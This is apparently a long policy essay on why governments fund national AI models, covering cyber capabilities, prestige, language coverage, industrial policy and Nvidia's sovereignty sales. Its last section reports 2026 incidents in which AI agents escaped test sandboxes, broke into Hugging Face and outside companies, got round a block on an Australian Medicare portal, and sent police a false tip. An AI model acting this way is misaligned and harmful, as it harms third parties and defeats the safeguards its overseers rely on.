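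AI models have quickly become better at simulated cyber attacks. In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, reported on how models performed in a simulated attack on a company's network. Over eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though none finished it. A full attempt cost about £65. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, then found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step simulated attack, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, in three attempts out of ten. A later version succeeded in six out of ten.

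The trend was also accelerating. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could finish alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore’s Law* (2026).

These simulations make attacks look easier than they are, because the networks are small and undefended and the model starts with access to them. AISI cautioned that its results do not show how models would perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The NCSC also found that attacks by the models it tested tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

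Defenders have gained from the same abilities. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. An NCSC pilot that used frontier AI to search government code for weaknesses found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that keeping pace with frontier AI would "almost certainly be critical" to cyber resilience over the next decade.

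The same agency's records also support the best objection to spending heavily on AI for defence. Its review of the year to August 2026 covers 337 incidents that needed its help. The agency saw no AI use in real attacks that made a new class of attack possible, and most successful attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with attackers exploiting public-facing software, sending deceptive messages, misusing valid accounts or getting in through remote access services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. A national language model will do little to protect an organisation that leaves its servers unpatched for months.

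But the figures show how attackers got in, not how quickly they found the opening. An attack on public-facing software counts as a familiar route even if AI discovered the flaw the day before. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, expects a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents because attackers can now find old weaknesses at far greater scale. His remarks are an argument for repairing systems faster, which AI can help with, although someone still has to install the repairs.

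Britain seems to be acting on this. It has announced £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national system of automated defence, and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in vital services, but neither sum pays for a national frontier model.

Woodward and Rogoyski make the best case for worrying about access to frontier models. An underfunded hospital that runs old software faces better-equipped attackers but can't use the new defensive tools. They argue that a country would be in the same position if its adversaries had frontier models and its own defenders did not. This is a reason to secure access to the best models, but building a national model helps only if it is close to the frontier, and so far no national model built from scratch has come close.

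### The race between the United States and China

The producer states build for a different reason, their rivalry with each other. Even if two rivals would both be safer going slowly, each fears that it alone will slow down while the other gains better weapons, intelligence and means of cyber attack. If neither can check what the other is doing, both hurry.

The American and Chinese governments both describe AI as a competition. The White House titled its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. China's State Council called AI a new focus of international competition in its 2017 plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese leaders also speak of cooperation, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation to promote it. But American limits on chip sales and China's draft export controls fit the competitive statements better.

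The history of the atomic bomb suggests that fear of rivals can move governments even when nobody knows what a technology will do. Sagan writes that during the Second World War none of the main powers was certain an atomic bomb was possible, but all knew that others might be working on one. That fear was the main reason for the American, British, German, Soviet and Japanese programmes.

Sagan's warning about stated motives applies here too. Officials who want a budget and companies that want investors both benefit from talk of a race. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI developers' announcements about dangerous cyber abilities are partly publicity, because the companies must keep raising enormous sums. The rivalry could still be real, but these incentives are a reason to discount claims of urgency from people who profit from it.

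A better objection is that the argument assumes neither side can verify the other's restraint. Under the security explanation, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works because each state will hold back if its neighbours do, and the treaty gives it some confidence that they are holding back, or at least a warning if they stop. The United States and China have no comparable arrangement for AI. If they could build one, fear of the other would no longer be a reason to hurry, but until then a government that slows down alone takes a real risk.

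For states other than the United States and China, the race is a much weaker reason to build. If Britain or Japan stopped training models, China would not overtake the United States. A middle power may have a regional rival, but both can download the same open-weight models, so a national model gives an advantage only if it is better than those. The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails for middle powers. A small nuclear arsenal can deter a much larger one because a single bomb can destroy a city, but a weaker AI model does not deter a stronger one.

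Middle powers that talk about security often mean bargaining power. In a speech published by the government, Britain's technology secretary described AI sovereignty as greater control and leverage in priority areas, and rejected the idea of going it alone. The Tony Blair Institute goes further and considers it counterproductive to equate autonomy with full technological control.

### When a weaker model is good enough

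A model behind the frontier can be enough for tasks without an opponent, as with Ticino's translation model. A defence ministry could use one to translate intercepted messages, search its archives or summarise old software. In cyber defence, being a few months behind can matter a great deal, because an attacker with a better model may find a flaw that the defender's model misses.

In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. The gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A long attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with the closed models it matched.

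Kimi K3, released later, completed the 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get quite the same performance from them.

Whether an open-weight model is enough depends on the enemy. The NCSC has seen Russian attackers adapt open models instead of building their own, and a defender with the same models would be roughly level with them. China is harder to match because it has strong developers, and the 2025 campaign showed that a Chinese group could also use an American model. AISI regards the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. A country without the best closed models loses that time, and a national model like Lumen Sovereign would restore it only if it were much stronger than expected for its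 budget.

On the battlefield, a general-purpose frontier model may matter less than data. Ukrainian officials, in a statement published by the Tony Blair Institute, credit AI with saving lives every day through autonomous systems, fire control and a live picture of the fighting. These systems probably depend more on recordings from the front than on a general-purpose model. Ukraine's national language model is a separate project, for which it is fine-tuning an existing model. Few countries have a stronger security reason to build one from scratch, but a country at war has little money to spare for it.

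## Prestige, national language and domestic industry

Switzerland trained a model from scratch in peacetime, while Ukraine is adapting an existing one during a war, so military need can't explain the difference. Fear of depending on a foreign supplier explains only part of it, because a government could ease much of that fear for far less money by storing a copy of an open-weight model. Governments also want the prestige of having their own model, AI that handles their languages well, and work for their own companies and universities.

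### How to recognise prestige

Prestige is the value a government gets from being seen to have a technology, apart from anything the technology does. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) treats recognition by other states as one of four meanings of sovereignty, taken from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. It cites Canada, whose plan for national computing power also signals that the country belongs among the serious computing nations. Sagan's norms explanation of why states build atomic bombs also rests on a wish to have what great powers have.

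One test of whether a government wants prestige is whether it would still pay for a model if nobody could see the result. A government that feared only being cut off from foreign models would be content to run a downloaded one without publicity. A government seeking prestige needs others to notice, so it will tend to launch models at summits and claim to be the first or the largest. It will also pay for a flagship model where a cheaper service would meet the need.

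All of these signs can mislead. A summit gives engineers a useful deadline, and companies boast to please investors regardless of what their government wants. Spending is stronger evidence, but a government that overpays for a model may be buying skills or independence as well as attention.

### India and its summit

India used its AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 to present models from the companies Sarvam AI, Gnani and Socket AI and from BharatGen, a consortium of nine institutes set up by the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay. Indian Defense News' *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates Indigenous AI Innovation* (2026) reports that the models often beat the leading foreign ones on tests in Indian languages, and that the summit drew $250 billion in pledges for AI infrastructure.

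The summit probably set the timing of these launches more than it caused the projects. The government started its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, and BharatGen received its grant in September 2025. Launches also continued long after the summit. Three more models appeared in November 2026, and the government added another family, Chariot-1, on 26 November, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

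The mission's budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.2 billion, looks more practical than the ceremony did. According to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, 44 per cent of the money goes to shared computing power and 19 per cent to models. The shared pool had more than 45,000 chips by June 2026, and 237 projects had used it by August. Start-ups can rent a chip for about ₹65 an hour, or roughly 75 American cents. Spending the largest share on cheap chip rental for other people's projects suggests that the government does not care mainly about appearances.

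The November models are also small. The largest, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters, and Socket AI designed it to work on networks with no internet connection. BharatGen has trained a model with 17 billion parameters and eventually wants to reach one trillion, according to Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer*. That goal doesn't prove a wish for prestige, since larger models are usually better, but India's farms and clinics don't obviously need a model that large.

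### South Korea's competition

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a project to develop the country's best domestic AI model and picked five teams to compete. The target was 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The government planned to evaluate the teams every six months, drop the weakest and give the last two more computing power and the title "K-AI". Koreans often call the project the selection of a "national team", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026).

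The contest required teams to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 this rule eliminated a favourite, the cloud company of Naver, which runs the country's main search engine. The ministry found that Naver had adapted an existing foreign model, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*. KBS World's *LG führt bei Koreas Projekt für eigenständige KI* reports that Naver had passed the technical test but had used part of a model from Alibaba. An adapted Alibaba model might have served Korean users just as well, and nobody could have switched it off. The rule makes sense if the aim is to gain prestige by showing that Koreans can build a model alone, or to train them to do so, but we can't infer from the rule which aim mattered more.

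The next round is better evidence, and it counts against prestige as a motive. In August the judges dropped Motif Technologies, a start-up whose model the ministry itself ranked tenth in the world on a public index and first among models from outside the United States and China. A government that wanted the model foreigners would most admire would probably have kept Motif, but the ministry said the start-up had scored lower on usability and practical application (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

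At the same briefing, though, the second vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the results strengthened South Korea's place among the world's three leading AI powers. India can also claim third place, since a Stanford ranking of national AI activity put it there in November 2025.

By the autumn the 95 per cent target looked out of reach because the leading models had improved quickly. The government announced a second project, to start in 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. It plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The state will take shares in the venture, and private companies must match its investment. The project will cost the state almost three times as much as India's whole mission.

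Ryu set a modest goal for this spending. In an interview reported by Ahn Se-jun of the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), he called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies and hoped instead for a model nearly as good as the best Chinese open ones. If the project meets this goal, South Korea will have spent billions on a model close in quality to ones it can download for free.

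South Korea's government wants a frontier model for national security and for defence against cyber attacks. Chinese weights would be awkward to rely on for these purposes, and Chinese companies might stop publishing them. President Lee Jae Myung called the planned model "a national strategic asset" in his budget speech of 2 November, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026).

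Seo Hyo-bin of iNews24 (2026) reports that the same budget proposal included 250 billion won for "AI for Everyone", a programme that would provide chatbots and agents running on Korean models to as many as 10 million people a day. That is about a nineteenth of the sum for the frontier project. Everyday public use therefore can't justify the larger project, so the case for it has to rest on security, industry or prestige.

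The budget that the National Assembly passed on 2 December gives the science ministry 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). This is very close to the government's request, so the Assembly seems to have kept almost all of the frontier funding.

### The Emirates and Falcon

The United Arab Emirates drew attention with its models before "sovereign AI" was a popular phrase. In mid-2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B, which displaced Meta's LLaMA at the top of a public ranking of open models. The institute's next model, Falcon 180B, was the largest openly available language model until Meta released Llama 3, according to *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025). A government that wanted attention would probably seek such distinctions, but the prestige they bring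 can be brief in a fast-moving field, and Meta soon took both back.

Later Emirati models focused more narrowly on Arabic. The Abu Dhabi company G42 and the American chip company Cerebras built a 13-billion-parameter model for Arabic and English, and in 2025 the institute added the first Arabic model to the Falcon series.

The Emirates have meanwhile put enormous sums into data centres, including a planned one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. Such a cluster can earn money by renting out computing power, while a model that is famous only briefly can't. But a government can show off a data centre too, so the change in spending doesn't prove that prestige matters less.

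### Languages that foreign models serve badly

A language model learns from text, and there is far more English text online than Marathi or Khmer. A model trained on little text in a language makes more mistakes in it. It also tends to split words in that language into more fragments, so the same sentence takes more computing and money to process. A company in California has little commercial reason to fix this for a language whose speakers are few or poor.

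Das (2026) complains in *India focuses on GPU subsidies and 'BharatGen'* that an Indian farmer who wants to ask about crop insurance in Marathi still has to translate the question into English. The Indian government wanted national models to cover all 22 of the country's officially listed languages by June 2026. BharatGen has also built speech-to-text and text-to-speech models, which help people who can't read well. Das doubts that the government's collection, then about 5,500 datasets, was enough for so many languages and their dialects. By July 2026 it held more than 14,000, though the number of datasets is a poor measure of how much good text each language has.

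Singapore has addressed the language problem for a small fraction of what South Korea plans to spend. Its research programme for a South-East Asian language model had a budget of around $53 million, according to Dale. The programme produced SEA-LION, an open-source family of models that supports 11 languages, including Indonesian, Thai, Tamil and Burmese. According to Yew and colleagues, SEA-LION has a reputation for outperforming the leading companies' models on Indonesian languages.

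Singaporeans mostly work in English, so SEA-LION is more useful to people in neighbouring countries than to them. This is probably why CSET classifies Singapore's main motive as soft power. A government can gain influence by being useful to people in other countries, which is different from topping a ranking, though both bring it credit abroad.

Some governments also worry about the history their citizens learn from foreign models. South Korea controls a small group of islands called Dokdo, which Japan claims. An answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 described their ownership as disputed, contradicting the South Korean government's position that there is no dispute. Yew and colleagues report that the answer prompted Korean efforts to build models that reflect the national view of history. Taiwan had similar reasons for developing a model called Taide, which is meant to counter Chinese influence.

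A model with a better grasp of Korean grammar is clearly an improvement, but one that repeats the government's view of a territorial dispute may inform its users less well. GPT-4 had described the dispute accurately, since Japan does claim the islands. Taiwan has a stronger case for a domestic model, because Chinese developers must follow Chinese political rules, and their models can spread Beijing's views abroad. Either country could change such answers much more cheaply by fine-tuning an open-weight model than by training one from scratch.

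Switzerland's Apertus is the best-known attempt to build a model entirely at home. CNAS presents Ticino's translation model, the adapted version of Apertus that beat Meta's Llama Scout, as an example of accepting a weaker model in exchange for domestic control.

The comparison shows that a small model adapted to one task can beat a stronger general one, but not that Switzerland had to train the model itself. CNAS does not say whether anyone fine-tuned Llama Scout on the same documents. If nobody did, the extra training may account for most of the difference. The better argument for Apertus is that the Swiss know how they trained it and could train another.

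### Who gains at home

When a government pays for a national model, some of its citizens earn a living from the decision. In India the clearest beneficiary is Sarvam, which raised $346 million of the $399 million that went to start-ups working on Indian languages in 2026 (Business Standard, *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share*, 2026). On 16 June, just after Sarvam raised $300 million and four days after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan argued that India must invest in domestic models, computing power and talent (Business Today, *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional*, 2026).

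Raghavan may be right, but he is not a neutral source. The state is also gaining an interest, as it is set to acquire 1 or 2 per cent of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing time, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

Universities benefit as well. The mission's largest grant, ₹1,059 crore (about $120 million), went to BharatGen, which has an academic founder, Ganesh Ramakrishnan. He told Mint that people only truly understand AI models when they build them from scratch. Anand Mahindra, one of India's best-known industrialists, wrote to his shareholders that India must create AI as well as consume it. The mission supports a subsidiary of Tech Mahindra, part of his group.

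The South Korean ministry that runs the contest has grown with it. Its proposed AI budget for 2027 was 84 per cent higher than this year's and made up more than half of all government spending on AI. Banks and investment funds have also joined in. The Korea Times' *Public Growth Fund to invest over $7.55 bil. in key AI-related sectors* (2026) reports that a public-private fund created in late 2025 will put more than 10 trillion won into AI-related businesses in 2027. It also quotes the head of the financial regulator calling finance "one of the biggest beneficiaries" of AI.

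These people may be sincere, since a professor who has spent a career on language technology will naturally believe the country needs it. But their advice reaches ministers far more often than the views of taxpayers, who each pay a little and have little reason to study the subject.

### Selling sovereignty

Foreign companies also profit from the wish for independence, and Nvidia has worked hardest to encourage it. European officials began discussing digital sovereignty in about 2020. In November 2023 Nvidia's Jensen Huang raised the subject on an earnings call and told a conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". Nvidia launched its sovereignty programme the following February.

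Nvidia had a commercial reason to sell to governments. Its biggest customers, a few American cloud companies, had begun to design their own chips, and governments were new buyers with large budgets. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that by June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories" in 25 countries, from Ecuador to Vietnam. An AI factory is a complete data centre that Nvidia designs in advance, sometimes ready within 90 days. Nvidia often works with the national telephone company, which runs the centre and keeps the data in the country. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

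In June 2025 Huang told an audience in London that Britain was the largest AI ecosystem in the world without its own infrastructure. Soon afterwards the British government promised £1 billion for computing power, in addition to the money for its new national supercomputer. Dale calls Huang's criticism somewhat self-serving, since Britain would fill its new data centres largely with Nvidia's chips. The remark is unlikely to have caused the spending, because governments take longer than that to plan a budget. Nvidia's campaign also cannot explain Falcon, which came before it. Nvidia probably had more effect by naming existing worries and offering a product to address them.

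The large American cloud companies also sell services marketed as sovereign. In one version, Microsoft or Amazon runs the service and the customer gets extra controls, such as encryption keys that the company doesn't hold. In another, a local partner runs the machines. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that this promise is in effect an admission that Washington could issue such an order. They conclude that these products often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it.

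Governments seeking technological independence also offer incentives to foreign technology companies. India offers a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign cloud providers that build data centres there, and the same budget expands the country's programme for technological independence.

### The comparison with oil

Yew and colleagues compare this business with the twentieth-century oil industry. They set two maps side by side. Esso, an American oil company, published the first in 1942 to show how oil would win the war. Nvidia showed the second to investors in 2024 to illustrate its sovereign AI projects around the world. In both, a company presents its product as the source of national power.

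The comparison goes beyond advertising. Before Middle Eastern governments nationalised their oil, American and British companies held concessions, which gave them exclusive rights over large areas of land. A government could be formally sovereign while a foreign company controlled the country's most valuable resource. Yew and colleagues worry that governments buying "sovereign" AI could end up in a similar position, with the seller deciding what sovereignty includes. They recommend measuring how much technology the buyer receives and tracing what happens to the buyer's data.

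The comparison between oil companies and AI companies fails in two ways. Oil companies came to extract a resource, while AI companies come to sell something. AI companies can also build data centres almost anywhere, whereas oil companies had to go where the oil was.

A government that has paid for its AI chips owns them, which is more than an oil concession gave the host country. But the oil states had oil that the companies needed, and they eventually used it to take control. A government that seized an AI factory, by contrast, would have ageing chips and no claim on the next generation.

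### How a programme outlives its first reason

Stopping a programme after a few years of funding hurts the companies that hired staff because of a promise and the officials who would have to explain what the money achieved. If the original reason for the programme fails, both groups have cause to look for another. Sagan's domestic politics explanation predicts this for atomic bombs, and South Korea is a recent example in AI.

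The Korean contest was meant to produce a model close to the world's best. In September 2026, with that target slipping, the press reported that the ministry was reviewing whether to hold the final round. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied on Facebook that the contest would continue because "Not all AI needed in industries has to be a massive frontier model". *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) also quotes an industry official who wanted any new frontier project linked to the old one because companies had already committed so much. Three days after Bae's post, Ryu confirmed that the contest would now focus on models for particular industries.

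Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the government feared ending the contest would damage the skills and companies it had built up. Ryu also said the ministry had to consider what the two finalists expected to gain and their trust in government policy. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, thinks companies and public bodies will prefer the frontier model if it works, and asked whether the older project was worth continuing "just to comply with the policy".

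However, the Korean coalition does not get everything it wants. The contest eliminated Naver, one of the country's most powerful technology companies. The ministry had first planned to give the frontier project to the two finalists, but opened it to other companies because handing more than 10,000 chips to two firms would look like favouritism. Seo Hyo-bin, also in iNews24 (2026), reports that an opposition member of parliament, Park Jeong-ha, still warned that the venture could give a few companies a monopoly. Bae may also simply have changed his mind for good reasons, since industry does use small models.

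*Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) describes a wider version of this mechanism, borrowed from theories of how war built the European state. Leaders who see a sharp rivalry over AI set up agencies, funds and laboratories to compete. Those institutions then tend to see the world as a competition, which strengthens the leaders' belief and brings more investment. Wang finds this pattern in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore.

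Wang's idea is stronger than the evidence for it. The study measures leaders' perceptions of rivalry partly from their official speeches, and leaders have reasons to exaggerate rivalry when they want funding. All four countries studied also built up their AI capacity, so the study can't show that countries whose leaders perceived less rivalry built less.

If Wang and Sagan are even partly right, an accident at an American laboratory should have little direct effect on such a programme. Sarvam would keep its contracts, and American models would be no better at Marathi. The accident may even add to a national model's prestige by damaging its competitors' reputations. It would change these incentives only if it threatened the people who benefit at home or persuaded voters to care more than they do now.

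### The case for building a model that lags

Defenders of industrial policy (government support for chosen industries) can accept much of this and still favour the spending. They judge a programme by the companies and trained people it leaves behind, and a country can gain both from a model that few foreigners use. The official who spoke to Nam credited the Korean contest with enlarging the country's pool of talent. Of the three remaining teams, LG is developing models for power stations, chemicals and biotechnology, and the start-up Upstage is working with a Korean chip designer, FuriosaAI. South Korea is also building a model for its shipyards, which have data that no American laboratory can easily get.

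Supporters add that other countries already favour their own companies. President Macron complained in November 2025 that China buys Chinese products and the United States prefers American ones, while Europe in effect prefers foreign products. He wanted a European preference in public purchasing.

A young industry may need such a start, but industrial policy fails when the protected companies never learn to compete. Another difficulty is that the Korean frontier project will spend more than four-fifths of its public money on Nvidia's chips, which supports an American company, though Korean engineers will learn from using them. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University has urged the government to define what the frontier model is for, and to consider upgrading existing models so that it does not pay twice for the same data.

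Results in India are modest so far. The mission has produced 62 prototypes and deployed 20 AI tools in public institutions, and Mint reports that industry opinion of its progress is mixed. Two years is a short time for a new industry, so it is too early to call the mission a failure.

A useful sign of success would be customers choosing the national models when they are free to choose others. This may soon be harder to observe in India, where the government may ask defence, aerospace and other critical sectors to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The security argument for this is reasonable, but sales to customers who have been told what to buy would be weak evidence of the models' quality.

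## What governments did after the AI accidents of 2026

If contracts and careers at home sustain a national programme, an accident in an American laboratory should change little. The second half of 2026 was a first test of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, including a government's. Several governments responded by planning stricter rules for AI companies. None of them appears to have paused its own programme, and some announced new ones.

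### The accidents and the harm they did

Most of the accidents happened while developers were testing their models. Before releasing a model, a developer may give it hacking exercises to learn how much it could help a criminal, often with its safeguards lowered to show its full ability. The exercises should take place in a sandbox, a group of computers with no access to the internet.

Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its own models were responsible. According to Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. The models escaped the sandbox and searched Hugging Face's database for secret information that would help them in the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security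 incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the digital keys that the company's services use. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public, but when it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began to search its own test records. On 30 July it reported that three Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs to find these cases, according to Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026). It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. But a misunderstanding with a testing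 partner had left the internet connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). These accounts describe no harm beyond the unauthorised access.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside company's online service during a test. Meta did not name the company or describe what the model had accessed, so the harm is unknown.

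The cases at Anthropic and Meta were both caused by an error in a test environment run by Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, report another OpenAI case from the same week, in which the model attacked a real website because it had the same name as the fictional target. Three companies had reported what was largely one contractor's mistake, and a minister reading the news in August could fairly blame carelessness. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to dismiss, because those models found their own way out.

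The agent that got into an Australian government system was researching medical spending at OpenAI's request, not doing a hacking exercise. On 18 June it tried the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked its access to some files, it found a way around the block. It read non-public aggregate health statistics, internal file names and parts of the portal's program files, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, according to Information Age, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI's agents had also visited three other Australian government sites, where Marles said they had reached only public information.

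More cases came out in the autumn. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. On 9 October Anthropic admitted in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune described one case in October, in which a small Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through their website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

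### Australia

The Medicare case shows how a government reacts when an accident reaches its own computers. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

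Australian ministers were courting OpenAI throughout this period. Marles travelled to California in early September to discuss cooperation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other technology leaders. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese flew there on 18 September, probably a day before his office heard of the break-in (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*). Albanese then complained to Altman in person and announced the break-in on 24 September.

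Albanese set up a task force, led by his own department, to find out whether OpenAI had broken any law and whether the government's procedures for AI incidents had gaps. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation. Albanese also promised urgent advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the portal, asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site.

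Legislation will take longer. The government was already preparing AI laws to start in 2027. In July 2026, two months before it knew of the break-in, it had created an Office of AI to oversee national standards. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), the government may now require AI companies to report break-ins by their own products. Australian firms must already disclose break-ins within 72 hours. The accident gave the government a better argument for a law it wanted anyway, much as the June cut-off strengthened the case for the European Commission's technology package.

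Albanese did not turn against the industry. He told the United Nations on 24 September that "We can't ignore AI or prevent it". OpenAI has an Australian partner for a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, and Anthropic has one for a 2.16-gigawatt site in Queensland. Both projects were awaiting official approval when the news broke. Policy experts expected planning authorities to look harder at whether such companies benefit the places where they build. The government already wanted data centres to supply their own energy and limit their water use, but it has shown no sign of opposing their construction.

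Voters would probably have accepted something tougher. In a Lowy Institute poll in June, before anyone outside OpenAI could have known about Medicare, 64 per cent of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and 34 per cent thought the opposite. Washington might discourage tougher rules, since it has already objected to Australia's social media laws. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the government has decided local worries matter more.

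Australia is a less useful example for national models, because the plans at stake there were mostly to host American companies. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, did argue that the country's digital independence depends on having enough skilled people at home to secure its own systems. His members are technology workers who would gain from that policy, but it would also have helped, because the portal was an old system and the warning about it sat in a mailbox for more than a day.

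### The call for control of frontier models

On 21 September the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at the United Nations, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal refers directly to the accidents, stating that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. Twenty-two leaders, representing twenty countries and the European Commission, signed it at the launch.

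Norway and Finland asked companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious accidents. They also wanted United Nations members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when models pass certain levels of ability. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

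None of this is binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call does not create an agency or define the levels of ability that would trigger a meeting. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison sentences or fines in the billions for those responsible, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

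The signatories also did not ask for a slowdown, though some company leaders went further. In July, a week after OpenAI's admission, senior staff from competing laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for government help in building tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

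A government could therefore sign the call and go on building without contradicting itself. The new duties would fall mainly on makers of frontier models, and hardly any of the signatories has such a company. A minister could even quote the call in favour of a national laboratory, since the leaders wanted better oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI" and wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity and expertise. Signing required very little of most of these governments, so it is weak evidence that the accidents changed their plans.

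### Europe opens a laboratory and prepares investigations

The Commission opened a competition to build up to seven AI gigafactories on 30 July, the same day that Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins. *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026) puts the public money at up to €10 billion and says the Commission hopes for €20 billion or more in private investment. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the EU would pay up to €500 million towards each of four smaller projects and up to €1 billion towards each of three larger ones. The member states would match the EU's total of up to €5 billion. The Commission had first revealed the plan in February 2025, so the accidents can't have prompted it, and they did not delay it.

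Four weeks later, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot spoke to French employers. Barrot warned of a "kill switch" in the hands of those who control the strongest models. Both speakers were preoccupied with dependence on foreign technology, as Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026) had found European politicians to be in June. Von der Leyen told the employers to scale up, according to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026).

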